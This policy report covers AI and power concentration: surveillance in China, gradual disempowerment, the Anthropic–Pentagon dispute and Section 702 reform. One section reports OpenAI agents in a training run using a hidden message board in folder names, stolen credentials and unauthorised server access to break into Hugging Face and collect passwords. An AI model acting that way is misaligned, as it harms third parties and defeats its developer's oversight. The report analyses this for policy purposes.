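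The places that bought the technology were often the ones most prone to unrest, so simply comparing them with other places could not show whether it worked. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather again. In a prefecture with an average amount of police facial recognition, a one-standard-deviation increase in weather favourable to unrest went with 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. With one standard deviation more facial recognition, the figure was 0.69 (0.92 − 0.23), a quarter less. When agencies had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. AI purchases by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments. But the standard error of the 0.23 estimate is half as large as the estimate, so the true reduction could be anything from almost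 nothing to about half.

Police forces that bought the technology also hired fewer people a year later, and more of their recruits worked at desks. This is modest evidence for Forethought's premise that AI can replace some of the people a ruler depends on. Two years after its first contract in a place with recent unrest, a supplier had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%, and some were for ordinary businesses. These suppliers were also more likely to start exporting, so repression in China may have helped develop products that other governments can buy.

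The study by Beraja and colleagues is good evidence that surveillance can help an existing ruler stay in power. But China was an autocracy long before its police bought any of this software, so the study cannot show that the same purchases would turn a democracy into an autocracy. The researchers also do not claim that China's government owes its stability mainly to AI. Their records show what police bought but not how they used it, and the main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which issued almost 40% of the security contracts in Xinjiang, a region with especially heavy surveillance. Censorship could hide some unrest from the news reports, although the researchers found similar totals in other sources, including Radio Free Asia.

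An OpenAI researcher describes how that might happen in a personal post, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. East Germany needed one in a hundred citizens as an informant, in addition to its full-time secret police. If AI systems staffed a tax agency, its leaders could investigate their political enemies on a large scale without anyone leaking the plan or refusing to take part. Each system might behave properly without having any information about why the leaders chose a particular taxpayer, whereas a human auditor who reads the news might guess. The researcher thinks current models could do much of this work. Human staff are an imperfect safeguard, though, as the IRS showed when it processed ICE's address requests with so few checks.

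### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence through many small decisions to replace them with AI, a loss of control that requires neither a plot nor a disobedient machine.

Kulveit and colleagues, like Hadshar, think governments would have less reason to look after people whose work and taxes they no longer needed. They suggest that governments' dependence on people's work and taxes may matter even more than elections, and they apply the same reasoning to companies, which now need people as workers and customers.

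Each step could make sense to the person taking it, because a company that kept people in charge might lose business to one that did not, and a country that kept a human army might fall behind a rival. As wages shrank, people would have less to spend, and more of the economy would serve AI systems and their owners. AI companies could then use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. People might end up safe and well off but with little say or, in a worse outcome, struggle to afford necessities because AI systems can outbid them for land and energy.

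Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI with today's oil states, which need less from their citizens and can use oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. The comparison only partly supports their argument. Norway has a great deal of oil money and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. An economic crisis or angry voters might well interrupt it.

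Surveillance matters here, as in the other two threats. Protest and revolt are the public's last resort, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help states predict and stop unrest before it puts pressure on anyone. The Chinese data suggest that this has begun on a small scale. But the officials who order the surveillance might not keep their own power for long, because they could come to rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

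Responsibility would also be hard to assign. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many actors and no single defining event. A court can order an agency to stop sharing tax records, but it has nobody to restrain when thousands of employers and officials each make a lawful decision to use AI.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

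A much faster kind of loss of control happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to May. During training, an agent meant to work alone left a note in a shared software store, asking other agents for a missing file. Agents began to use the store as a message board and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage in July did not understand its importance. They rebuilt the store and unintentionally erased the messages. Within days, agents had made a new board by hiding messages in folder names.

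By then OpenAI was giving its agents a difficult hacking test, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for answers elsewhere, found exposed login details for Hugging Face and used them to break in. METR, a research institute that investigated the incident independently, found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and about 1,200 used the message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

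Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack. The phrase "arguably unauthorized" appears in one agent's recorded reasoning about it, but the attack continued. It did not improve the agents' scores. Most already had the right answer but wrongly expected the test to check how they had found it. OpenAI received its first useful security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

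The incident is strong evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its agents for days without noticing. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems will try to rule anyone, because these agents were trying to complete a hacking task that OpenAI had set them. Still, they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and some began to collect passwords that might be useful later. An AI system may therefore acquire power as a step towards an ordinary goal. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during tests, so the problem is not confined to OpenAI.

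### How five remedies perform

Most proposals were designed for one of these threats, so it is worth checking what each would do about the others.

| Remedy | State abuse | Entrenchment | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant requirement | Helps directly | Hinders a head of state, but not a company executive | Almost no effect |
| Ban on a use | Helps if it binds the agency concerned | Can protect protest | Might keep people in some government jobs; does not stop unauthorised actions |
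| Independent audit of models | Helps little | Could find secret loyalties | Could find dangerous behaviour early |
| Government oversight of laboratories | Could make it worse | Restrains executives but may strengthen a head of state | Helps if officials have the expertise |
| Wide access to models | Could help or harm | Makes exclusive access less likely | Probably makes it worse |

A warrant requirement would make entrenchment harder because a leader who wanted to search his opponents' messages would first have to persuade a judge. This works only while judges are independent and agencies obey them. Supporters of warrantless searches say that people can die because of the delay. Delay could also matter if the FBI were investigating a plot inside an AI company, although an emergency exception should cover an imminent coup. But an executive who trained a model to be secretly loyal to him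 would not need anyone's messages. A warrant rule would not restrain AI agents either, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so even though hacking was already illegal.

Bans on particular uses also address both state abuse and entrenchment. If the findings from China hold elsewhere, a ban on police facial recognition would help keep protest possible, though police would lose a way of finding missing people and dangerous suspects. A ban on AI judges or autonomous police units could also slow gradual disempowerment, because it would keep people in jobs where refusing an order matters. Governments that feared falling behind their rivals would be reluctant to accept such a ban. Bans do little about systems that act without permission. For example, in many of the tasks where OpenAI's agents found a way online, the company had not enabled internet access.

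Independent audits work better against entrenchment and loss of control. An auditor who examines a model for secret loyalties could also notice agents cooperating when they should not. METR wants companies to log misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. People who fear human plotters should want this too, because an executive who had secretly ordered an attack could otherwise blame it on runaway agents.

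Audits protect much less against state abuse, since police can misuse a model that passes every test. The OpenAI researcher proposes that developers track the risk of mass surveillance as they already track the risks of bioweapons and hacking. A reader replied under *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that surveillance may look just like ordinary data analysis to someone who cannot see its purpose. If so, an auditor would have to examine how the government uses the model as well as the model itself, and officials are least likely to allow that when the work is classified.

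The auditors also have to be independent. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*, a speech at Britain's AI safety summit, Kak (2023) asked whether evaluators would have the money, access and legal protection they needed. Kak runs the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. She also warned that companies' voluntary promises to allow testing would remain fragile until national laws required it.

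Such laws introduce government oversight, which involves the trade-off Hadshar described between restraining companies and strengthening officials. Inspectors might make a company pause unsafe training, but a president could use the same powers to learn what the best models can do and to punish companies that refuse to help him. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which using a healthy institution to correct a failing one leaves the healthy one more vulnerable. For example, a government that taxed AI companies to support unemployed workers would come to depend on those companies.

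The trade-off is smaller for some kinds of oversight than others. If companies had to report incidents like the one in July, officials would learn about the companies' failures but not about their customers. They would learn a great deal about the public from a list of everyone who uses a powerful model. Hadshar also favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI, so that courts and legislatures can keep up with a president who has it. Doing without oversight also has risks, since OpenAI failed to act on warning signs for weeks while it was supervising itself.

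Wide access to models would make it harder for a small group to have capabilities nobody else has. Hadshar thinks it could also help ordinary people to organise and defend their interests, though plotters could use the same tools. Wide access probably makes loss of control more likely. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to match its agents' abilities soon, and many of the people running them will have fewer safeguards than OpenAI had. Wide access could help either to expose state abuse or to carry it out, because a journalist could search government records with the same model that a small police force uses to search residents' messages.

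Digital-rights groups and safety researchers could also disagree about open models, even if both wanted to prevent a coup. People can download an open model and use it in private, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can keep a record of what every customer asks. But the company can withdraw that model if it is dangerous, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

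### Whether surveillance reform is enough

Some people think entrenchment begins with present abuse. Kak argued that a few companies now dominate AI because they grew rich on a surveillance business model and used it to accumulate data, computing power and staff, while regulators were slow to act. On this view, limiting surveillance should not wait for more advanced AI. A leader who wants to stay in power will use whatever databases and contracts already exist, and officials who have broken one privacy law without consequences may be more willing to break another.

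Others reply that even perfect surveillance law would not address secret loyalties or loss of control. Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI stopped improving now, she would not be very concerned about extreme power concentration. She would expect some companies to have a lot of influence, but within the historical range. If she is right, surveillance with today's technology can do serious harm without making anyone's power permanent, and decisions about how companies train future models may matter more than decisions about warrants.

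These views mostly concern different routes to power, so they conflict less than they seem to. A president already commands the police and the tax office, so weak surveillance law helps him a great deal, and reforms made now could remove some of that help before AI makes it more useful. The evidence from China supports this part of the argument. Weak surveillance law would help a company executive who controls the training of a leading model far less, and it had nothing to do with the attack on Hugging Face. Someone who thinks companies or AI agents are the greater danger can support a warrant rule and still reasonably put most of their effort into audits.

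## The Anthropic-Pentagon dispute over domestic surveillance, 2026

Early in 2026 the US government told Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, to drop a limit on surveillance, and blacklisted it when it refused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, often writes about the dangers of advanced AI. EFF and the ACLU supported the company in court, but this is weaker evidence of common ground between the two movements than it appears. Anthropic is a military supplier, not a campaign group, and other digital-rights organisations accused it of helping the Pentagon commit war crimes.

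### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two refusals

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical way to enforce them. At first the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

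That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every usage limit and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he said existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. Claude may become reliable enough as it improves, but better AI would make the gap in the law more serious.

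On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put the words "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

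Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. He formalised the designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him to say they were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

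### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. According to OpenAI's published account, the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had rejected, and ruled out domestic mass surveillance largely by referring to existing laws. OpenAI also said it would run the models only on cloud servers, with its own safety software, and that employees with security clearances would stay involved.

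After criticism, OpenAI said in early March that it had added a more specific term barring the Pentagon from intentionally using OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

The added term is useful because it mentions purchased data. But the word "intentionally" could still allow a good deal of surveillance, since officials already describe the collection of Americans' messages under Section 702 as incidental. OpenAI has published only extracts, so outsiders cannot check how the terms interact.

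Just after OpenAI won the work Anthropic had lost, Amodei called OpenAI's technical safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his employees. If those safeguards work as described, OpenAI would have a better chance of noticing misuse than Anthropic had, because Anthropic relied on the contract alone.

### What counts as mass surveillance

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", the Maryland radio station WFMD reported. If he was right, "all lawful uses" already excluded such surveillance, and the Pentagon would have lost nothing by accepting Anthropic's wording.

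No federal statute defines mass surveillance or bans it by that name. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act regulates "electronic surveillance", which it defines by how an agency gets information, not by how many people the information covers. The USA Freedom Act prohibits bulk collection, but only under particular powers. A 2022 executive order defines bulk collection, but only for signals intelligence, which mainly means intercepted communications. A government lawyer would therefore ask whether any step in a programme needed a court order, not whether the programme was mass surveillance.

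The Pentagon's intelligence rules treat information that the public can buy as publicly available. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not believe it needed a warrant to search location data it had bought, and that its analysts had searched Americans' data in five investigations over two and a half years. The investigations were few, and the agency required special approval for each search, but an AI system could examine everyone in the same data at little extra cost.

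Suppose the Pentagon bought a year of location records from a million phones and used an AI model to flag everyone who had visited both a military base and a protest. As the government reads the law, it would not need a warrant to buy or analyse the records. Most people would still call this mass surveillance. The Pentagon's rules forbid its intelligence agencies from collecting information on Americans solely to monitor protected speech, but officials could cite the base's security as a second purpose.

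Press accounts suggest that this kind of analysis was central to the dispute. They report that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk commercial data about Americans, such as their movements and purchases. In his leaked memo, Amodei reportedly said that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing bulk acquired data. This is one side's account of a private negotiation, and the offer does not appear in the court's account of the talks. If Amodei's account is accurate, both sides could oppose mass surveillance because they defined it differently.

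A contract could avoid much of this confusion by describing the activity it forbids. For example, it could bar the agency from using a model to analyse records about Americans it does not individually suspect, however it obtained the records. The Pentagon would probably find that harder to accept, because the ban would cover things the Pentagon can now do legally.

### Two designations and two rulings

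Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the government's measures | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins | 25 September: government wins, 2–1 |
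| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Late November 2026 | Designation struck down | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The government's entire official justification was a four-page memo in which Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. It had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, continued negotiating after the designation, and later discussed working with the company on Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities.

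Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during a battle. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it.

Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's right to criticise the government without punishment, but it gives the company no right to sell Claude on its own terms, because she said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) notes that she did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech.

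The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and read unclear parts of the law in the government's favour. The majority cited evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. A model that refuses an order in combat could lead to deaths even if its developer meant no harm.

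These two incidents look less serious in Lin's account. The researchers worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped solve the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the operation, but Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The majority could still uphold the designation because it did not require proof of bad intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law required such proof.

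The courts interpreted different laws, so most of their reasoning does not conflict, but their views on free speech are harder to reconcile. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims as well.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national-security officials filed a brief in support, arguing that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November, the government opposed the request, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels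 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed similar pro-government rulings before.

The California victory has therefore not restored Anthropic's defence work. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for battlefield management or weapons development. These limits are much broader than the two in the court record, and he did not mention surveillance.

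### Who should set limits on military AI

The government argues that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces use lawful technology. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The government's best evidence is Michael's sworn statement that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to have to ask Anthropic for an exception during a missile attack.

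In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because this leaves commanders uncertain about what the system will do.

This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it do, but a poor reason to tell every military contractor to stop all business with Anthropic or to remove Claude from agencies that have nothing to do with defence. The designation that survived is narrower, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April notes that contractors may still use Claude in work for other customers. The judges also gave weight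 to the country being at war, and did not want to make the military keep a supplier it no longer trusted.

Part of Michael's memo resembles Forethought's warning about secret loyalties. He feared that the Pentagon would depend on a hostile company's "black box" with hidden biases or backdoors. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. If so, the Pentagon has as much reason to examine OpenAI's models as Anthropic's. A company that planned to sabotage its customer would also have little reason to argue about the contract in public.

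The dispute also shows a weakness in Forethought's advice to buy military AI from several developers. Competition made Anthropic's refusal much less effective, because the Pentagon had another developer ready to sign.

### The weaknesses of Anthropic's limits

EFF agreed with Anthropic's refusal but did not want Americans' privacy to depend on private negotiations between the military and a few executives. It blamed Congress for leaving the public reliant on "the whims of private companies". A company can change its terms when it needs money or gets a new chief executive. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 2026, and some of them may want it to win back government contracts. A law would bind every supplier, but until Congress passes one, a contract can at least make officials negotiate over uses they would otherwise not have to discuss.

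The surveillance limit also protected only Americans. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence, making much the same distinction between Americans and foreigners as Section 702. An organisation that regards privacy as a human right would say that a German's messages deserve protection too. Anthropic could reply that American law makes the same distinction, and that an intelligence agency has little use for a model it cannot use to study foreigners. But the distinction has proved hard to maintain under Section 702.

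Anthropic's other work makes it an odd ally for opponents of surveillance. Since 2024 it has supplied Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, whose software ICE uses to choose whom to deport. By April 2026 the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model. EFF acknowledged that Anthropic was not "morally unimpeachable" and might allow surveillance uses under some conditions. The company opposes "mass" domestic surveillance, a position that allows it to accept other kinds.

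The financial cost of the refusal is also hard to know. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But the D.C. Circuit's April order cited evidence that the publicity had brought Anthropic customers, and in November investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion. Amodei could not have counted on this in February, when he faced the loss of a large customer and a threat from the president. The refusal is better evidence of conviction than a press statement would be, but later companies may notice that OpenAI got the contract.

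### The friend-of-the-court briefs

*Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) compares the briefs that outside groups filed in March. Most supported Anthropic, though for different reasons.

| Who filed | Side | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), EFF, Cato Institute and others | Anthropic | The government is punishing Anthropic's speech and forcing it to make Claude express things against its wishes |
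| ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) | Anthropic | Privacy law has not kept up with AI, so Anthropic's public advocacy for limits matters and deserves protection |
| Nearly 50 Google and OpenAI employees | Anthropic | Today's AI is not safe for autonomous targeting, and nobody should use it for domestic mass surveillance |
| Access Now, Center for Constitutional Rights, Abolitionist Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project | Neither | The Pentagon and Anthropic are already breaking the law together |

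FIRE, EFF and Cato made two arguments with quite different consequences. Lin accepted the retaliation argument, which would only bar officials from punishing critics. The other argument was that Claude's answers express Anthropic's views, so making the company change them is compelled speech. Developers could use this argument against safety laws too, since a company might say that if the government may not force it to make its model answer a question, the government also may not force it to make the model refuse. A catastrophic-risk organisation that wants legal limits on dangerous models could fully support the retaliation argument but would have reason to worry about the compelled-speech argument.

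The ACLU and CDT focused on surveillance. In a press release about their brief, the ACLU said AI could reveal intimate details of people's lives from data that agencies already collect or buy. It warned of discriminatory profiling and of people becoming afraid to speak. The two groups praised Anthropic but wanted Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would restrict government purchases of personal data whichever AI company won the contract.

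The Google and OpenAI employees wrote in a personal capacity. They could judge the technology's reliability better than the lawyers could, and they supported a competitor of their employers. They also warned that the designation would discourage people in the industry from openly discussing the risks of AI.

Access Now and its partners objected to the whole relationship between Anthropic and the Pentagon. They argued that the Pentagon was using Claude to help select targets so quickly that people had no time to check whether an attack was lawful, and accused both parties of "already jointly committing war crimes" in the war with Iran. The Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court* (2026) quotes Michael De Dora of Access Now as saying that neither a company nor the Pentagon "gets to define for themselves" what is safe or lawful in AI-assisted targeting.

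Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons covered only systems that attack without a human decision. Access Now and its partners were worried about people who approve a machine's suggestions too quickly to judge them, which the limit did not address. The groups' accusation about Iran was not at issue in either lawsuit, but it explains why they would not side with Anthropic even though they had strong reasons to oppose domestic surveillance.

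### The dispute as evidence of common ground

The dispute shows that both threat models can lead to the same demand without either side having to accept the other's view of future AI. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay that called for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", which is close to what Forethought means by entrenchment. The ACLU supported the same limit on surveillance because of what agencies can already do with Americans' data.

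The dispute is weaker evidence of an alliance. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows no catastrophic-risk organisation among those that filed briefs in the Washington case up to late August, and neither does Lima-Strong and Hendrix's list of the March briefs. The employees came closest, but they wrote as individuals and filed separately from the ACLU and EFF. The briefs were parallel statements, the weakest form of cooperation on a scale that runs up to shared sacrifice.

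There may be good reasons for the absence. Anthropic already had plenty of support and capable lawyers, and an organisation that wants to restrain AI companies might not want to side with one in court. FLI and Encode worked through Congress instead, where they could support a limit on every supplier. Ten days after Anthropic sued, they signed the letter on Section 702 alongside the ACLU and EPIC.

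## Joint positions in 2026, from surveillance law to the Pro-Human AI Declaration

Campaigners sent members of Congress at least eight letters about Section 702 in 2026, including the one that FLI and Encode signed in March. Catastrophic-risk organisations signed at least three of them. The law expired in June because Congress could not agree on how to renew it, but the surveillance continued. FLI also published a declaration on AI in March, with principles on power and liberty, but none of the leading digital-rights groups were among the supporters it announced.

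### Who signed which letter

Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, organised the March letter with the Project On Government Oversight. A week earlier, 90 groups had urged Democratic leaders to resist a renewal without new safeguards, according to Free Press (2026). The table compares the March letter with six later ones. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), an alliance of civil-rights organisations, published the April and August letters.

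| Letter | Signers | Main demand | Catastrophic-risk organisations | Did EFF sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | 133 | Close the data broker loophole | FLI, Encode, Alliance for Secure AI | No |
| 24 April | 38 | Close the data broker and backdoor search loopholes | None | No |
| 1 June | 78 | Close both loopholes, with two further reforms | Alliance for Secure AI | Yes |
| 11 June | About 100 | Vote against any renewal that leaves the loopholes open | None | No |
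| 18 June | 14 or 15 | Close both loopholes | Americans for Responsible Innovation | No |
| 18 August | 20 | Close both loopholes | None | No |
| 12 November | 27 | Keep the renewal out of the defence bill | None named in press accounts | Yes |

FLI, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI were the three safety groups that signed the March letter. FLI helps to fund Encode, so their signatures were not fully independent. The Alliance for Secure AI is a non-profit led by the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser that warns the public about advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, is harder to classify because its aim is broader than preventing catastrophe. It wants binding federal rules to protect workers, consumers and children from advanced AI.

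The March letter called only for closing the data broker loophole, not for requiring a warrant for backdoor searches, the reform that split the House evenly in 2024. The Alliance for Secure AI and ARI later signed letters calling for both. FLI and Encode did not sign the April, June or August letters, so the text they signed covers only one of the two main reforms.

Little can be inferred from their absence, because the organisers may have invited only the kinds of advocates who signed. The signers of the April letter described themselves as privacy and civil-liberties advocates, and the signers of the August letter as advocates for civil rights and marginalised communities.

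ARI's letter went to committee leaders in both chambers. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) published the House version, which has 14 signers. Rocco's announcement for ARI, *Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Close Surveillance Loopholes Supercharged by AI*, also gives the total as 14 but lists 15. The extra group, the National Hispanic Media Coalition, may have signed only the Senate version. The letter claims that AI can do an investigator's work in seconds and cites the experiments by Lermen and colleagues on identifying anonymous accounts, so AI research has started to supply evidence for a privacy campaign much older than the technology.

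Digital-rights and civil-rights groups now make the argument about AI independently of safety organisations. The April letter warned that AI would let agencies "effortlessly sift through vast quantities of data". The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights argued in August that such tools would do most harm to the communities the government already watches most closely. It described the case of Xiaoxing Xi, an Asian-American academic whose messages the FBI allegedly searched for in Section 702 data. Agents then arrested him at home and held his wife and daughters at gunpoint. The Justice Department eventually dropped the case. The letter also mentioned a contract that Customs and Border Protection signed in 2026 with Clearview AI, whose database holds more than 50 billion facial images.

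According to the same letter, the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Chatrie v. United States* that people can expect privacy even in data that another party collects. This weakens the argument based on the 1979 ruling on phone records. The decision does not settle whether the government may buy data from brokers, because the government treats buying data differently from demanding it.

### Three bills to renew and reform the law

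In their letter of 1 June, EPIC and its partners supported three bills that would each have renewed Section 702 with new limits.

| Bill | Sponsors named in the letter |
|---|---|
| Government Surveillance Reform Act | Senators Mike Lee (Republican) and Ron Wyden (Democrat); Representatives Warren Davidson (Republican) and Zoe Lofgren (Democrat) |
| Security and Freedom Enhancement (SAFE) Act | Senators Mike Lee (Republican) and Dick Durbin (Democrat) |
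| Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act | Representative Andy Biggs (Republican) |

All three bills would require agents to get a warrant, or an individual order from the surveillance court, before reading an American's messages in the Section 702 database. The exceptions were much like those in the warrant amendment that failed in 2024. The 2024 version of the SAFE Act would have let agents search first and required them to go to a judge only if they found something they wanted to read. That would have spared the court many applications, because most searches find nothing.

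All three bills would also limit what agencies may buy from data brokers. Agencies could still get the same data with a warrant, a court order or a subpoena, whichever the law requires for that kind of record. Investigators can often issue a subpoena without asking a judge, so a judge would not review every request.

The bills would also narrow the definition of which companies must help with Section 702 surveillance, a definition Congress widened in 2024. They would give a larger role to the outside lawyers whom the surveillance court can appoint to argue for privacy. Without these lawyers, the judges hear only from the government. The Senate approved a similar expansion of the lawyers' role in 2020 by 77 votes to 19.

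The former officials who wanted a simple renewal had argued that rules on data brokers do not belong in a surveillance bill. In a footnote to the March letter, Demand Progress and its partners conceded that closing the loophole means amending a different statute, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. But they pointed out that the two laws share technical definitions and that Congress had considered the same reform during the previous renewal. Montana had also closed the loophole for its own agencies in 2025 by a unanimous vote. The officials' objection is tactical, since a separate bill would have no deadline.

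### How the law expired

Congress passed two short extensions of Section 702 in April, the second for 45 days, because party leaders could not pass anything longer. EPIC's coalition said that a five-year proposal would have made it easier for the government to use Section 702 data against Americans in court, and that an 18-month proposal would have changed nothing. It complained that leaders had always allowed votes on serious reforms during earlier renewals but were now refusing to.

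The House passed a three-year renewal of Section 702 on 29 April by 235 votes to 191. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a political briefing, describes the bill's main provisions. FBI lawyers, instead of supervisors, would approve searches for Americans. The office of the Director of National Intelligence would review every such search each month, and anyone who knowingly broke the rules could face criminal penalties. The bill also included an unrelated ban on the Federal Reserve issuing a digital currency.

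These restrictions were real, but they left the executive branch to supervise itself. Someone who thinks the fall in FBI searches for Americans since 2022 shows internal rules working could reasonably have voted for the restrictions. The coalition would not accept self-supervision because, as the April letter explains, the FBI had not logged the searches it ran through its filter function, so auditors could not check them afterward. A newspaper report cited in the letter says the surveillance court found a similar problem across the intelligence agencies in March 2026.

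On 11 June, Demand Progress (2026) and about 100 other groups wrote to 42 House Democrats who had voted for renewal, including Pete Aguilar, who chairs the House Democratic caucus, and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee.

The Senate voted 52 to 47 on 5 June against taking up the House bill. Seven Republicans were among the 52, including Lee, Rand Paul and Josh Hawley, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*. The other 45 must have been Democrats or independents who sit with them. The law expired on 12 June.

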